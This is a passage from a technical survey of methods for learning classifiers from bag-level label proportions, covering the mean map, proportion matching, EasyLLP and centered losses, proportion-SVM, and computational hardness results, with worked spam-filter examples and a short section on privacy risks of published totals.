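Patrini and colleagues give two error bounds. The first extends the result about the weights and applies to any way of estimating μ. If μ̂ is off by ε, the weights move by at most ε/(2λ + q), where q is a positive number that depends on the features and the curvature of the loss. The second bounds the error in the bag-level vectors αⱼbⱼ⁺ − (1 − αⱼ)bⱼ⁻, and it goes to zero as the similarities between bags go to zero. This second bound cannot be right in general. In the bag with proportion 0.8, class averages of 2 and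 −1 give 1.8, while 1.5 and 1 give 1.0. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it produces the same estimate, which cannot be close to both values. The mistake seems to come from a step in the supplement's proof that factors γ out of a matrix and leaves 1/γ where γ should be. The case for the Laplacian version therefore rests on experiments and on whether similar bags have similar class averages.

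### Alternating over consistent labelings

The proportions also constrain which labelings are possible, and neither version of the mean map uses this constraint directly. Patrini and colleagues' *alternating mean map* starts from the Laplacian solution and repeats two steps. It first picks the labeling with the lowest loss under the current classifier, among those that match the proportions. It then computes μ from that labeling and refits θ.

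The first step only requires sorting, even though there are many possible labelings. In each bag, the method labels the highest-scoring instances positive until it reaches the reported number of positives. If four emails have scores of 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.5 and the folder is 75% spam, the first three are labeled spam, including the one with a negative score. Neither step can increase the loss, and the procedure stops when the loss no longer falls by much.

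A second variant picks the labeling with the highest loss instead, and stops after a fixed number of rounds. A bound on the expected loss on new instances motivates this choice. The main term in the bound is the average training loss over all labelings that match the proportions. This average lies between the lowest and highest losses, so the first variant minimizes a lower limit on it and the second minimizes an upper limit. The average tends to grow as the bags become more mixed.

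### Results on fourteen datasets

Patrini and colleagues tested the methods on ten small datasets with at most 1,000 instances and four larger ones with 8,124 to 299,285. They clustered the instances of each small dataset into 2 to 32 bags. The Laplacian version with a tuned similarity scale had a higher AUC than the mean map in 38 of 50 comparisons and a lower one in 3. The alternating method that uses the lowest-loss labeling, when started from the fixed-scale Laplacian solution, had a higher AUC than the mean map in 38 comparisons and a lower one in 11.

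For the larger datasets, they grouped instances by the value of one feature and then deleted that feature. The table gives the AUC on five of the twelve groupings for the tuned Laplacian version and for the lowest-loss alternating method that starts from it.

| Dataset and grouping | Bags | Mean map | Laplacian | Alternating | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, by race | 5 | 0.752 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
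| Census, by job | 9 | 0.904 | 0.607 | 0.835 | 0.944 |
| Income, by race | 5 | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.812 | 0.906 |
| Marketing, by outcome of the last campaign | 4 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| Mushrooms, by cap color | 10 | 0.050 | 0.894 | 0.033 | 0.998 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where five proportions were enough for an AUC within five points of a classifier trained on about 200,000 labels. No method was reliably the best. The Laplacian version beat the mean map in eight of the twelve groupings and lost in the other four, including a 30-point loss on census jobs. On the mushrooms, two methods ranked almost every pair of instances backwards, while the highest-loss variant, started from the mean map's solution, had an AUC of 0.997 on the same bags.

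With only label proportions, it would be hard to know which of these classifiers to trust. Patrini and colleagues also tuned every method's settings using the true labels of validation data, which they note would generally not be available in practice, so their scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Whether publishing totals is safe

Quadrianto and colleagues warned that some ways of anonymizing data, such as publishing demographic summaries, may not protect privacy. They cited a study that measured drug use in cities from their sewage, and noted that combining such totals with detailed demographic data might reveal how likely particular people are to use drugs. Patrini and colleagues wrote that their results raise serious doubts about the safety of publishing summaries when the totals are accurate and individual features are informative.

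Part of this risk comes from the relation between features and labels, and part from what a total reveals about the people in it. In *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024) measure the second part as how much better an attacker who already knows how features relate to labels can guess a person's label after seeing the totals of random bags. If the features carry no information, the gain is at most √(p(1 − p)/k) for bags of size k, or about 6 percentage points for bags of 64 with p = 0.5. With informative features, the gain also goes to zero as bags grow. The five census proportions would look fairly harmless by this measure, because it leaves out the relation between features and labels that Patrini and colleagues' classifier learned from them.

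Large bags thus protect a person's label, but they do not prevent someone from learning to predict it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also found that, at most levels of protection, flipping each label at random with a fixed probability gave classifiers at least as accurate as aggregation did. Random flipping also has a formal privacy guarantee.

### Linear and kernel models

The loss splits for any classifier, but the labels enter through a single average, μ, only if the score is linear in the features. The average of y(θ·x) is then θ·μ, where μ is the average of yx. With a score of x², the learner would need the average of yx² instead, which it cannot compute from μ. For example, for a positive with x = 1 and a negative with x = 3, the average of yx is −1 and the average of yx² is −4.

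The learner can get around this by choosing the nonlinear features in advance. If it adds x² as a feature, each bag also has an average of x², and the mean map works as before. Kernel methods do this implicitly for very large feature sets, and are covered by both Quadrianto and colleagues and Patrini and colleagues. But a neural network changes its features throughout training, so it would need a new mean operator after every update. *Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization* (2019) calls the restriction to linear models a "fundamental drawback" of the approach.

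For random bags, Applebaum and colleagues avoid the restriction by estimating a separate covariance for each model they consider. They compute the covariance, across bags, between a label's proportion and the average loss the bag's members would have if they all had that label, then multiply it by k. This works for any model and any loss. Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared the mean map with their own corrected labels, which also work for any model, and found that the two performed very similarly with linear models.

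## Matching bag proportions, and correcting the loss when matching misleads

The mean map only works for scores that are linear in a fixed set of features. *Proportion matching* works with any model. The learner averages the model's predictions over each bag and adjusts the model until these averages are as close as possible to the reported proportions. With the square loss, it minimizes the average over all bags of

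(h̄ − α)², where h̄ = (h(x₁) + … + h(x_k))/k.

If a filter gives the four emails in a folder spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, their mean h̄ is 0.65, and a reported spam share α of 75% gives a squared loss of 0.01. The log loss, −α log h̄ − (1 − α) log(1 − h̄), is another common choice.

Yu and colleagues analyzed this approach under the name *empirical proportion risk minimization* (EPRM). They proved that the number of bags needed to predict the proportions of new bags about as well as those of the training bags grows only with the logarithm of k. The result holds for any dependence between the instances in a bag, as long as the bags themselves are independent. It does not by itself guarantee accurate predictions of individual labels.

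### Matching every total exactly

*Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a strict form of EPRM. Each classifier outputs 0 or 1, and a bag counts as a mismatch unless the predicted number of positives equals the reported number. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest mismatched bags. When each bag contains one instance, this is ordinary training with labels.

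Li and colleagues prove that the strict rule learns from random bags if some classifier in the class labels every instance correctly. The proof has three steps:

1. *New bags rarely mismatch.* The perfect classifier matches every training bag, so the chosen one must too. A class of limited complexity is unlikely to contain a classifier that does this by luck. With enough bags, the chosen classifier therefore mismatches a new bag with probability at most ε, for a small ε.
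2. *The classifier is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.* Each instance on which the chosen classifier and the perfect one disagree changes the predicted total by +1 or −1. An odd number of such changes cannot cancel, so a bag with an odd number of disagreements is always a mismatch. If the error rate is e, this happens with probability ½ − ½(1 − 2e)^k. For k = 16 and e = 0.02, the probability is 24%, so a classifier that mismatches at most 2% of bags cannot have an error rate of 2%. In general, any error rate between ε and 1 − ε would cause too many mismatches.
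3. *It is not nearly always wrong.* Suppose the class contains the complement of each classifier, which makes the opposite predictions. The complement of the perfect classifier matches only bags that are exactly half positive, which make up at most 19.6% of random bags of 16. A classifier that is nearly always wrong therefore mismatches most training bags, while its complement matches most of them, so the learner would have picked the complement.

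The third step needs bags of at least 11 examples, but a learner with smaller bags can merge them. The number of bags required is roughly d log k/ε, omitting a factor of log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity. There must also be enough bags that ε is below 1/(4k).

### A worse classifier with better totals

The guarantee disappears when every classifier in the class makes errors. Suppose that all emails have the same features, that 60% are spam, and that the only candidates are "always spam" and "never spam". "Always spam" matches a folder only if every email in it is spam, and "never spam" matches only if none is. When k = 16, about one random folder in 3,500 is all spam, and almost none is entirely legitimate. Without such a folder, both candidates mismatch every folder and the learner cannot choose between them. Li and colleagues use this kind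 of example to show that the strict rule can need a number of bags that grows exponentially with k. But the learner also has the overall share of spam, which would quickly show that "always spam" is better.

The square loss avoids this problem because it also rewards near matches. But it can prefer the wrong classifier however many bags there are. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, there are three equally likely pairs of features and label, (x₁, 1), (x₁, 0) and (x₂, 1). In the spam case, these could be spam with a link, legitimate email with a link and spam without a link, so p = 2/3. The class has two classifiers:

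- h₁ marks emails with a link as spam. It misses the spam without a link and wrongly flags the legitimate email, so its error rate is 2/3.
- h₂ marks emails without a link as spam. Its only errors are on spam with a link, so its error rate is 1/3.

With random bags of 16, the expected bag loss is 0.042 for h₁ and 0.125 for h₂. The learner therefore picks h₁, which makes twice as many errors as h₂, and more bags make this choice more certain. The errors of h₁ tend to cancel because it has as many false alarms as misses on average. The errors of h₂ are all misses, so its totals are too low by an average of 5.3 emails per bag.

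The expected bag loss for any h and any random bags is

E[(h̄ − α)²] = R(h)/k + ((k − 1)/k)(E[h] − p)².

Here R(h) = E[(h(x) − y)²] is the instance-level risk, which is the error rate if h outputs 0 or 1, and E[h] is the average prediction over the population. The formula comes from expanding the square of the average of k errors, which contains k squared errors, each with mean R(h), and k(k − 1) products of errors on two different instances. These instances are independent, so each product has mean (E[h] − p)². As bags grow, the first term shrinks, and the loss increasingly measures whether the model has the right overall rate of positives. In the example, h₂ has the lower loss for bags of two or three, the losses are equal at four, and h₁ has the lower loss for all larger bags.

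We can undo this by multiplying the bag loss by k and subtracting (k − 1)(E[h] − p)². This gives the true error rates, 16 × 0.0417 − 15 × 0 = 0.667 for h₁ and 16 × 0.125 − 15 × (1/3)² = 0.333 for h₂. Li and colleagues' *debiased square loss* makes this correction by estimating E[h] with the average prediction over all instances and p with the average reported proportion.

Changing to the log loss does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that it also selects h₁ unless the number of bags is exponentially large in k. With 1,000 bags of at least 191 examples each, it selects h₁ with probability at least 95%.

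### Why flexible models mostly escape

According to the formula, matching with the square loss amounts to minimizing

R(h) + (k − 1)(E[h] − p)².

Given enough random bags, the selected model's risk is therefore no higher than this sum for any other model in the class. Matching works well if some model has both a low risk and the right overall rate. Neither classifier in the example has both. But if the class also contained η, which is 0.5 for emails with a link and 1 for those without, matching would select it, because its risk is 1/6 and its average prediction is 2/3.

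In 2023, Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that, for both the square loss and the log loss, η is the only minimizer of the expected matching loss on random bags if the model class contains it. The expected label proportion of a bag is the average of η over its members, so an optimal model h must have the same average as η in almost every bag. The differences h(x) − η(x) therefore add up to zero in almost every bag. Because the members are drawn independently, this sum can be constant only if each difference is constant, and that constant must be zero.

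Large neural networks can often come close to η. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why matching does well in practice despite their counterexample.

With the square loss, the class does not even need to contain η if the model can add any constant to its predictions. The model with the lowest risk then has E[h] = p, because otherwise shifting its predictions would reduce its risk. Its penalty is zero, so it also minimizes the sum. A linear regression with a constant term is therefore safe on random bags if there are enough of them.

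Busa-Fekete and colleagues drew 100,000 instances with features spread symmetrically around zero, grouped them into random bags of 500, and trained a logistic model with no constant term. Without a constant, the model's average prediction on such features is 50% whatever its weights, but about 86% of the instances were positive. During training, the bag loss fell while the loss on individual test instances rose.

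Even a small error in the overall rate matters when bags are large. With k = 100, a model whose average prediction is off by two percentage points has a penalty of 99 × 0.02² ≈ 0.04. If 5% of instances are positive, this penalty is nearly as large as the entire 0.0475 risk of a model that predicts 5% for every instance.

### Corrected labels: EasyLLP

Instead of comparing averages, a learner could train on each instance separately, using the bag's proportion as its label. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, show that this instance-level loss is a regularized form of the bag-level loss. For the square loss,

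(1/k) Σ (h(xᵢ) − α)² = (h̄ − α)² + (1/k) Σ (h(xᵢ) − h̄)².

The extra term penalizes differences between the predictions within a bag, but a classifier needs those differences to tell instances apart. In random bags with k = 100 and p = 0.05, the best prediction under this loss is 0.0595 for an instance that is certain to be positive and 0.0495 for one that is certain to be negative.

*EasyLLP*, the method that Busa-Fekete and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes this shrinkage. It relies on the identity for random bags from earlier, by which the corrected label ỹ = kα − (k − 1)p has an average of η(x) among instances with features x. Any loss on a yes-or-no label is linear in that label:

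ℓ(h(x), y) = y ℓ(h(x), 1) + (1 − y) ℓ(h(x), 0).

Replacing y with ỹ therefore leaves the expected loss unchanged. The same substitution works for the gradient, so a programmer can add EasyLLP to existing training code by replacing the labels and the loss function.

Suppose each folder holds 100 emails and 5% of all email is spam. If a folder contains eight spam emails, each email in it gets the label 8 − 99 × 0.05 = 3.05. If it contains two, each gets −2.95. For an email with a predicted spam probability of 0.1, the log loss is 2.30 if it is spam and 0.11 if it is not. The corrected loss is 3.05 × 2.30 − 2.05 × 0.11 ≈ 6.8 in the first folder and −2.95 × 2.30 + 3.95 × 0.11 ≈ −6.4 in the second. The learner can exploit the negative loss by pushing the predictions for the second folder toward 0, which makes the loss arbitrarily low.

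The noise in the corrected label grows with the bag size. In a folder of 100 emails, the corrected label has the same standard deviation as the number of spam emails, √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2, compared with 0.22 for a real label. In a folder of 1,000, it is 6.9. Averaging over the members of a folder doesn't remove this noise, because they all have the same corrected label. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that the variance of the loss estimate from one bag grows at most in proportion to k, and more slowly when p is close to 0 or 1.

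The EasyLLP loss estimate is noisy even for a perfect classifier. With bags of two, p = 0.5 and zero-one loss, a perfect classifier's estimated loss is +½ for about half of the bags and −½ for the rest, so the average over m bags typically differs from the true loss of zero by about 1/(2√m). Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that, when a perfect classifier exists, the excess risk of the classifier EasyLLP selects shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Much of the noise is common to all good classifiers, so it cancels when the learner compares them.

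EasyLLP is also sensitive to errors in p. If the true value is 5% and the learner uses 6%, every corrected label falls by 0.99 in folders of 100 emails. This is less of a concern with many random bags, because the average of their proportions estimates p precisely. With 1,000 such folders, the standard error of that average is about 0.07 percentage points, and an error of that size shifts the corrected labels by about 0.07.

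### Removing the noise by centering

Much of the noise in EasyLLP comes from how many positives happen to be in the bag, which has little to do with the model. Applebaum and colleagues remove this part. Let Δ(x) = ℓ(h(x), 1) − ℓ(h(x), 0) be the extra loss if the instance is positive. The instance-level risk is then

E[ℓ(h(x), 0)] + p E[Δ] + Cov(y, Δ).

The learner can estimate the first two terms accurately from the unlabeled features and the overall share of positives, and needs the individual bags only for the covariance between labels and Δ. In a random bag, each label is related only to the features of its own instance, so

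Cov(y, Δ) = E[(α − p)(Δ(x₁) + … + Δ(x_k) − k E[Δ])].

The *centered loss* of a bag is the sum of the first two terms and the product inside this expectation. As k grows, α − p shrinks like 1/√k while the other factor grows like √k, so the product stays about the same size. Applebaum and colleagues prove that the variance of the centered loss is at most 2.5 E[Δ²] for every bag size.

Suppose that Δ averages 2.2 over all email but 2.05 in the folder with eight spam emails among 100, and that the loss for a legitimate email averages 0.11 in both. The EasyLLP loss of the folder is 0.11 + 3.05 × 2.05 ≈ 6.4. The centered loss is 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.2 + (0.08 − 0.05)(205 − 220) ≈ −0.2. A low Δ means the model gives an email a high spam probability, so the centered loss is lower when the model's predictions are higher than usual in folders with more spam than usual. Centering also makes errors in p less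 harmful. In this example, using 6% for p instead of 5% changes the expected loss by about 0.02, compared with about 2.2 for EasyLLP.

For the square loss, Busa-Fekete and colleagues had introduced a similar idea in 2025. Their loss for a bag is

k[(h̄ − E[h]) − (α − p)]² + (E[h] − p)².

The debiased square loss of Li and colleagues equals this plus 2k(E[h] − p)[(h̄ − E[h]) − (α − p)]. The added term has mean zero, but its standard deviation grows with √k unless the model's overall rate is correct (E[h] = p). For the better classifier in the example with links, that standard deviation is 1.3 for bags of 16 and 2.5 for bags of 64, and the error rate being estimated is 0.33.

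Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared the three losses in a simulation with a single feature x spread evenly between 0 and 1, η(x) = x² and the model h(x) = x. The variance of the loss estimate grew linearly with k for EasyLLP and the debiased square loss. For the centered square loss, it stayed at about 0.034 until k = 256, when it rose to 0.055. They attribute this rise to their way of estimating E[h], which left fewer instances for the estimate when bags were large.

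In Applebaum and colleagues' experiments, plain matching had the lowest log loss for small bags, but on most datasets the centered loss was better for large ones. This fits the theory, because the bias of matching grows with the bag size k.

### How many instances these methods need

The guarantees for these methods give a number of instances n that is enough to keep the excess risk, which is the learned model's risk minus that of the best model in the class, to at most β. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the class.

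| Method | Agnostic | Realizable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with every label | 1/β² | 1/β | standard result |
| EasyLLP | k²/β² | k³/β (perfect classifier) | Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2023; Li and colleagues |
| Debiased square loss | k³/β² | k³/β (perfect classifier) | Li and colleagues |
| Strict matching | can be exponential in k | k/β (perfect classifier) | Li and colleagues |
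| Centered square loss | k/β² | k/β | Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2025 |
| Centered loss, other losses | k/β² | k/β | Applebaum and colleagues |

Li and colleagues' realizable results assume that some classifier makes no errors, which excludes noisy labels. The results in the last two rows require only that the class contain η. For losses other than the square loss, the k/β rate also requires a condition on the curvature of the loss, which the log loss meets if the model's scores are bounded.

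With bags of 100 and β = 0.01, the agnostic rates, ignoring constants, are 10⁸ instances for EasyLLP, 10⁶ for the centered losses and 10⁴ when every instance is labeled. The ratios indicate how much more data large bags require, but these are upper bounds and some are loose. When a perfect classifier exists, the debiased square loss and strict matching select the same classifiers, so the k³ in the table comes from the proof rather than the method.

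Busa-Fekete and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that the rate k/β cannot be improved in general. Their example uses a feature x that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under one rule, instances with x = 1 are positive with probability ½ + √β/2 and those with x = 0 with probability ½ − √β/2. The other rule swaps these probabilities. The two rules differ in risk by β, and half of the population is positive under each rule.

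Let β = 0.01, so that the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and take a bag of 100 instances with 55 ones and 45 zeros, a fairly typical imbalance. The expected number of positives is 50.5 under one rule and 49.5 under the other, a difference of a fifth of the total's standard deviation, which is about 5. The expected label of a single instance is 0.55 under one rule and 0.45 under the other, which is also a difference of a fifth of its standard deviation of 0.5. The proportion of the whole bag is therefore about as informative as one label, so the learner needs about 1/β bags, whatever their size k, or k/β instances.

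Learning is much easier when the candidates differ in their overall rate of positives, because the learner can count positives across all bags and ignore how the instances are grouped. For example, n instances in bags are as informative as n labeled instances for choosing between "always spam" and "never spam". For two candidates whose average predictions differ by D, Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that the smaller of 1/D² and k/β instances is enough, provided that k is at least of order 1/β.

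### The role of random bags

The corrections and the rates in the table all assume random bags. The formula for the bag loss, for example, replaces the average product of two instances' errors with (E[h] − p)², which relies on instances in the same bag being independent. If similar instances are grouped together, this replacement is no longer valid.

Corrected labels can then make the predictions worse. In the earlier example with bags that contain only a's or only b's, the corrected labels averaged 1.3 and −0.3 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. EasyLLP and Applebaum and colleagues' centered loss, which have the same expected value in this case, would therefore push the predictions to 1 and 0. Plain matching would find the correct values.

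In Ma and colleagues' experiments with bags of similar images, both EasyLLP and the centered loss collapsed to predicting a single class. This is not clear evidence that the bag structure caused the collapse, because Ma and colleagues attribute it to negative loss values, which hurt both methods on random bags too.

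## Searching for the hidden labels: large-margin methods and computational hardness

The corrected losses need random bags, and the mean map needs class averages that stay the same from bag to bag. Another approach treats the hidden labels as unknowns and solves for them together with the classifier. Most of this work builds on the *support vector machine* (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to leave a wide gap, or margin, between the classes. With labels y = 1 or −1 and scores s = w·x + b, an SVM minimizes

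½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − ys).

The first term keeps the weights small, which widens the margin. The second term is the hinge loss, which is zero only for instances on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. C sets the balance between the two terms.

### Inverse calibration

The first SVM method of this kind works with bag averages instead of searching for labels. SVM scores are not probabilities, so practitioners often convert them to probabilities after training with a curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), a step called calibration. *SVM Classifier Estimation from Group Probabilities* (Rüping, 2010) reverses this step. The method fixes the curve in advance and converts each reported proportion α into a target score, t = log(α/(1 − α)). A bag that is 75% positive has a target of 1.10, and one that is half positive has a target of 0. The method then trains a linear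 function whose average score in each bag is close to the target.

The loss does not penalize errors within a tolerance of ε/(α(1 − α)). The tolerance is wider for proportions near 0 or 1, where a small change in α changes the target a lot. For pure bags the target would be infinite, so Rüping first moves their proportions slightly away from 0 and 1. Since the function is linear, a bag's average score equals the score of its average instance. Each bag therefore acts as one training point with its members' average features and a soft label.

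Rüping compared inverse calibration with the mean map on 12 datasets, using random bags of six sizes and six choices of kernel. Inverse calibration was more accurate in 293 of the 432 comparisons, tied in 4 and less accurate in 135. Its advantage was clearest for large bags, where it was more accurate in 55 of 72 comparisons with bags of 64, compared with 40 of 72 with bags of two.

However, the average score can represent a bag badly. Suppose a folder is 75% spam and a classifier gives its four emails scores of 3, 3, 3 and −9. The classifier marks three emails as spam, which is the right number, but the average score is 0, which corresponds to 50%. A classifier that gives all four emails a score of 1.10 has an average that corresponds to 75%, but it marks all four as spam.

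Averages can also point in the wrong direction. *∝SVM for learning with label proportions* demonstrates this with two artificial bags, one 60% positive and one 40% positive, where the average of the first lies on the negative side of the true boundary and the average of the second on the positive side. Inverse calibration and the mean map both got every instance wrong. A single feature is enough to reproduce the problem. Let the positives be the instances with values above zero, and take these two bags:

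- The first bag contains 1, 1, 1, −4 and −4. It is 60% positive and its average is −1.
- The second bag contains 4, 4, −1, −1 and −1. It is 40% positive and its average is 1.

The bag with more positives has the lower average, so inverse calibration learns that low values are positive and mislabels all ten instances. But this classifier marks two instances in the first bag as positive instead of three, so counting its positive predictions would reveal the mistake.

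### Proportion-SVM

*Proportion-SVM*, the method that the 2013 paper proposes, includes this count in the objective. It minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + C_p Σⱼ |α̃ⱼ − αⱼ|

over the classifier (w and b) and all the labels yᵢ. Here α̃ⱼ is the fraction of bag j that the chosen labels make positive, and C_p sets the cost of deviating from the reported proportion αⱼ. If the learner knows some of the true labels, it simply keeps them fixed. Without any proportions, the method becomes a form of clustering that splits the data at a wide gap. The method does not require stable class-conditionals, but it works best when there is a gap between the classes and no wider gap elsewhere.

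The first of two algorithms for this problem alternates between two steps. With the labels fixed, the problem is an ordinary SVM. With the classifier fixed, each bag is a separate problem, which the algorithm solves by sorting:

1. Label every instance in the bag negative.
2. For each instance, compute how much the hinge loss would fall if its label became positive.
3. Sort the instances by this gain. For each possible number of positives, the best choice is to flip the instances with the largest gains, because the losses of different instances simply add up.
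4. Compare the totals, including the penalty for missing the proportion, and keep the best.

Suppose a folder is 75% spam and its four emails have scores of 1.5, 0.2, −0.4 and −2. The hinge losses are 2.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 if the emails are legitimate, and 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 3 if they are spam. The gains from flipping the labels from legitimate to spam are therefore 2.5, 0.4, −0.8 and −3. The table shows the result for each number of spam labels, with the objective divided by C.

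| Emails labeled spam | Hinge loss | Distance from 75% | Total if C_p/C = 1 | Total if C_p/C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.75 | 5.05 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.25 | **1.65** | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.20 | **2.2** |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 5.45 | 7.7 |

With the smaller penalty, the algorithm labels two emails as spam despite the mismatch. With the larger one, it labels three, including the email with a score of −0.4. The next SVM is trained with that email labeled as spam, which tends to raise the email's score. The alternating mean map uses a similar sort but always matches the count exactly.

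Neither step can increase the objective, so the procedure converges, though possibly to a poor local minimum. To reduce this risk, the algorithm starts with a hinge-loss weight of C/100,000 and raises it by 50% at a time until it reaches C. It also runs several times from random labels (ten in the experiments) and keeps the solution with the lowest objective.

The second algorithm solves a convex problem instead, which has no poor local minima. It drops b and requires each bag's labeled proportion to be within a tolerance of the reported one. In the standard dual form of the SVM, the labels appear only as products yᵢyₗ, which are 1 when two instances share a label and −1 otherwise. The objective is convex in the matrix of these products, but the set of matrices that come from valid labelings is not convex, so the algorithm also allows weighted averages of those matrices. There are too many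 valid labelings to list, so it builds up a small set, repeatedly adding one whose constraint the current solution violates. Finally, it converts the averaged matrix back into approximate labels. Flipping every label leaves the products unchanged, so the algorithm uses the training bags to choose between the two versions.

### Results by bag size

The experiments used random bags and tuned every method's settings by its errors on bag proportions, without individual labels. The table gives the percentage of test instances each method classified correctly on two of the datasets, with a nonlinear kernel.

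| Dataset | Bag size | Mean map | Inverse calibration | Proportion-SVM, alternating | Proportion-SVM, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 2 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| DNA | 16 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| DNA | 64 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 92.5 | 85.3 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Heart disease | 16 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| Heart disease | 64 | 77.3 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 78.9 |

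On the DNA data, the alternating method lost only 3 points as bags grew from two cases to 64, while the mean map and inverse calibration lost 17 or more. On the heart data, the four methods performed similarly except on the largest bags. The alternating method also scaled well with a linear kernel. On a dataset of 271,617 cases in bags of 8,192 (only about 33 bags), it reached 90.2%, against 87.9% for inverse calibration.

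Another test used congressional voting records, with party as the label, and gave every bag the same proportion, 38.6%. The mean map and inverse calibration have no stable solution in this case. The alternating method still classified 94.2% of instances correctly with bags of eight and 86.7% with bags of 32. Many classifiers can match identical proportions, so the result depends on the preference for a wide margin. That preference presumably works here because members of a party tend to vote together. It could mislead the method in data where the widest gap separates something other than the classes.

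### Why exact search is hard

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best labels, and there is probably no fast algorithm that always does. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the size of the data could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm.

In the simplest case, the labels contain no noise and some linear threshold function (LTF) satisfies every bag, meaning that it predicts exactly the reported number of positives. When each instance has its own label, linear programming can find such a function efficiently, because a positive instance requires w·x + b > 0 and a negative one requires w·x + b ≤ 0, and both are linear inequalities. Bags with only one class are also easy, because they reveal the label of every instance in them.

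The difficulty already arises with mixed pairs, which are bags of two instances with one positive. Either the first instance has a positive score and the second does not, or the reverse. With m such pairs, there are 2^m combinations of linear inequalities. If both scores are nonzero, their product must be negative, which is a quadratic constraint on the weights w and bias b. The solutions do not form a convex set, because if (w, b) satisfies all the pairs, so does (−w, −b), but their average, zero, satisfies none.

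*Learnability of Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (Saket, 2021) gives an algorithm that works around this for bags of at most two examples. With a constant feature added to x, the score is w·x, and the product of two scores is x₁ᵀ(wwᵀ)x₂, which is linear in the matrix wwᵀ. The algorithm allows any positive semidefinite matrix M in place of wwᵀ and requires x₁ᵀMx₂ to be at most 0 for mixed pairs and at least 0 for the others. This is a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

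The matrix M factors as LᵀL, so x₁ᵀMx₂ is the inner product of Lx₁ and Lx₂. These two vectors are at least 90° apart for a mixed pair and at most 90° apart for a pair with equal labels. A random plane through the origin separates two vectors with probability equal to their angle divided by 180°. It therefore has at least a ½ chance of splitting each mixed pair and at least a ½ chance of keeping each pair with equal labels together. The plane also defines an LTF of the original features.

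If the plane splits a mixed pair, both the resulting classifier and its complement match the bag's total, but if a uniform pair stays together, only one of them does. The better of the two classifiers therefore satisfies, on average, at least half of the mixed bags and a quarter of the uniform ones. If a fraction u of the bags is uniform, this is at least ½ − u/4 of all bags, while linear programming alone satisfies at least u. These bounds are equal at u = 2/5, so one of the two methods always satisfies at least two fifths of the bags.

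Saket also proves that even when some LTF satisfies every mixed pair, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies noticeably more than half of them. The proof converts a puzzle called Label Cover into bags. In Label Cover, each node of a network needs a label that is compatible with its neighbors' labels. It is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labeling satisfies every link from networks where every labeling satisfies almost none. A labeling that satisfies every link translates into an LTF that satisfies every bag. If every labeling satisfies almost no links, then any LTF's predictions for the two members of a pair are almost independent. If each is positive with probability t, exactly one is positive with probability about 2t(1 − t), which is at most ½.

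### Larger bags and other kinds of rule

*Algorithms and Hardness for Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (Saket, 2022) extends both results. In its hard cases, no LTF does noticeably better than labeling each instance positive at random with the best fixed probability t. For bags of two, the hardest mix is one third all-positive bags and two thirds bags with one positive. The best choice is t = 2/3, which satisfies 4/9 of the bags of each kind. For bags of size k, the hard cases contain equal shares of bags with 1, 2, …, k positives. The best choice is to label everything positive, which satisfies only the 1/k of bags that are entirely positive. It is therefore NP-hard to beat a classifier that ignores the features.

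For bags of three, the reported total no longer determines which pairs of members have different labels. Saket's algorithm only ensures that two members of a mixed bag are at least 30° apart in the transformed space. A random plane then splits the bag with probability at least 1/6. When it does, either the classifier or its complement has the right total, so the better of the two matches the totals of at least 1/12 of the bags in expectation.

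Restricting the learner to simpler rules can make the search harder. An OR rule marks an email as spam if it contains at least one word from a list, and every such rule is also an LTF. In *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions*, Guruswami and Saket (2024) consider bags of at most two emails, where a single OR satisfies every bag. Saket's algorithm finds an LTF that satisfies at least two fifths of these bags, but it is NP-hard to find an OR that satisfies any fixed fraction, even 1%. The same holds for CNF formulas with a fixed number of clauses, which require several ORs to be true at once. For DNF formulas, which are ORs of AND conditions, it is NP-hard to satisfy any fixed fraction above one half if each condition has a bounded length.

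They also study parities, rules that are positive when an odd number of certain yes-or-no features are present. Bags of two are easy because the labels in a mixed pair add up to an odd number, which gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves a system of such equations. In larger bags, the total still determines whether the number of positives is odd or even, but it leaves more labelings open, and the achievable fraction falls exponentially as bags grow.

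| Bags | Rule behind the labels, and rule the learner may use | Fraction of bags an algorithm can satisfy | Fraction that is NP-hard to exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | LTF | 1/2 | 1/2 | Saket, 2021 |
| Size at most 2 | LTF | 2/5 | 4/9 | Saket, 2021; Saket, 2022 |
| Size at most 3 | LTF | 1/12 | 1/3 | Saket, 2022 |
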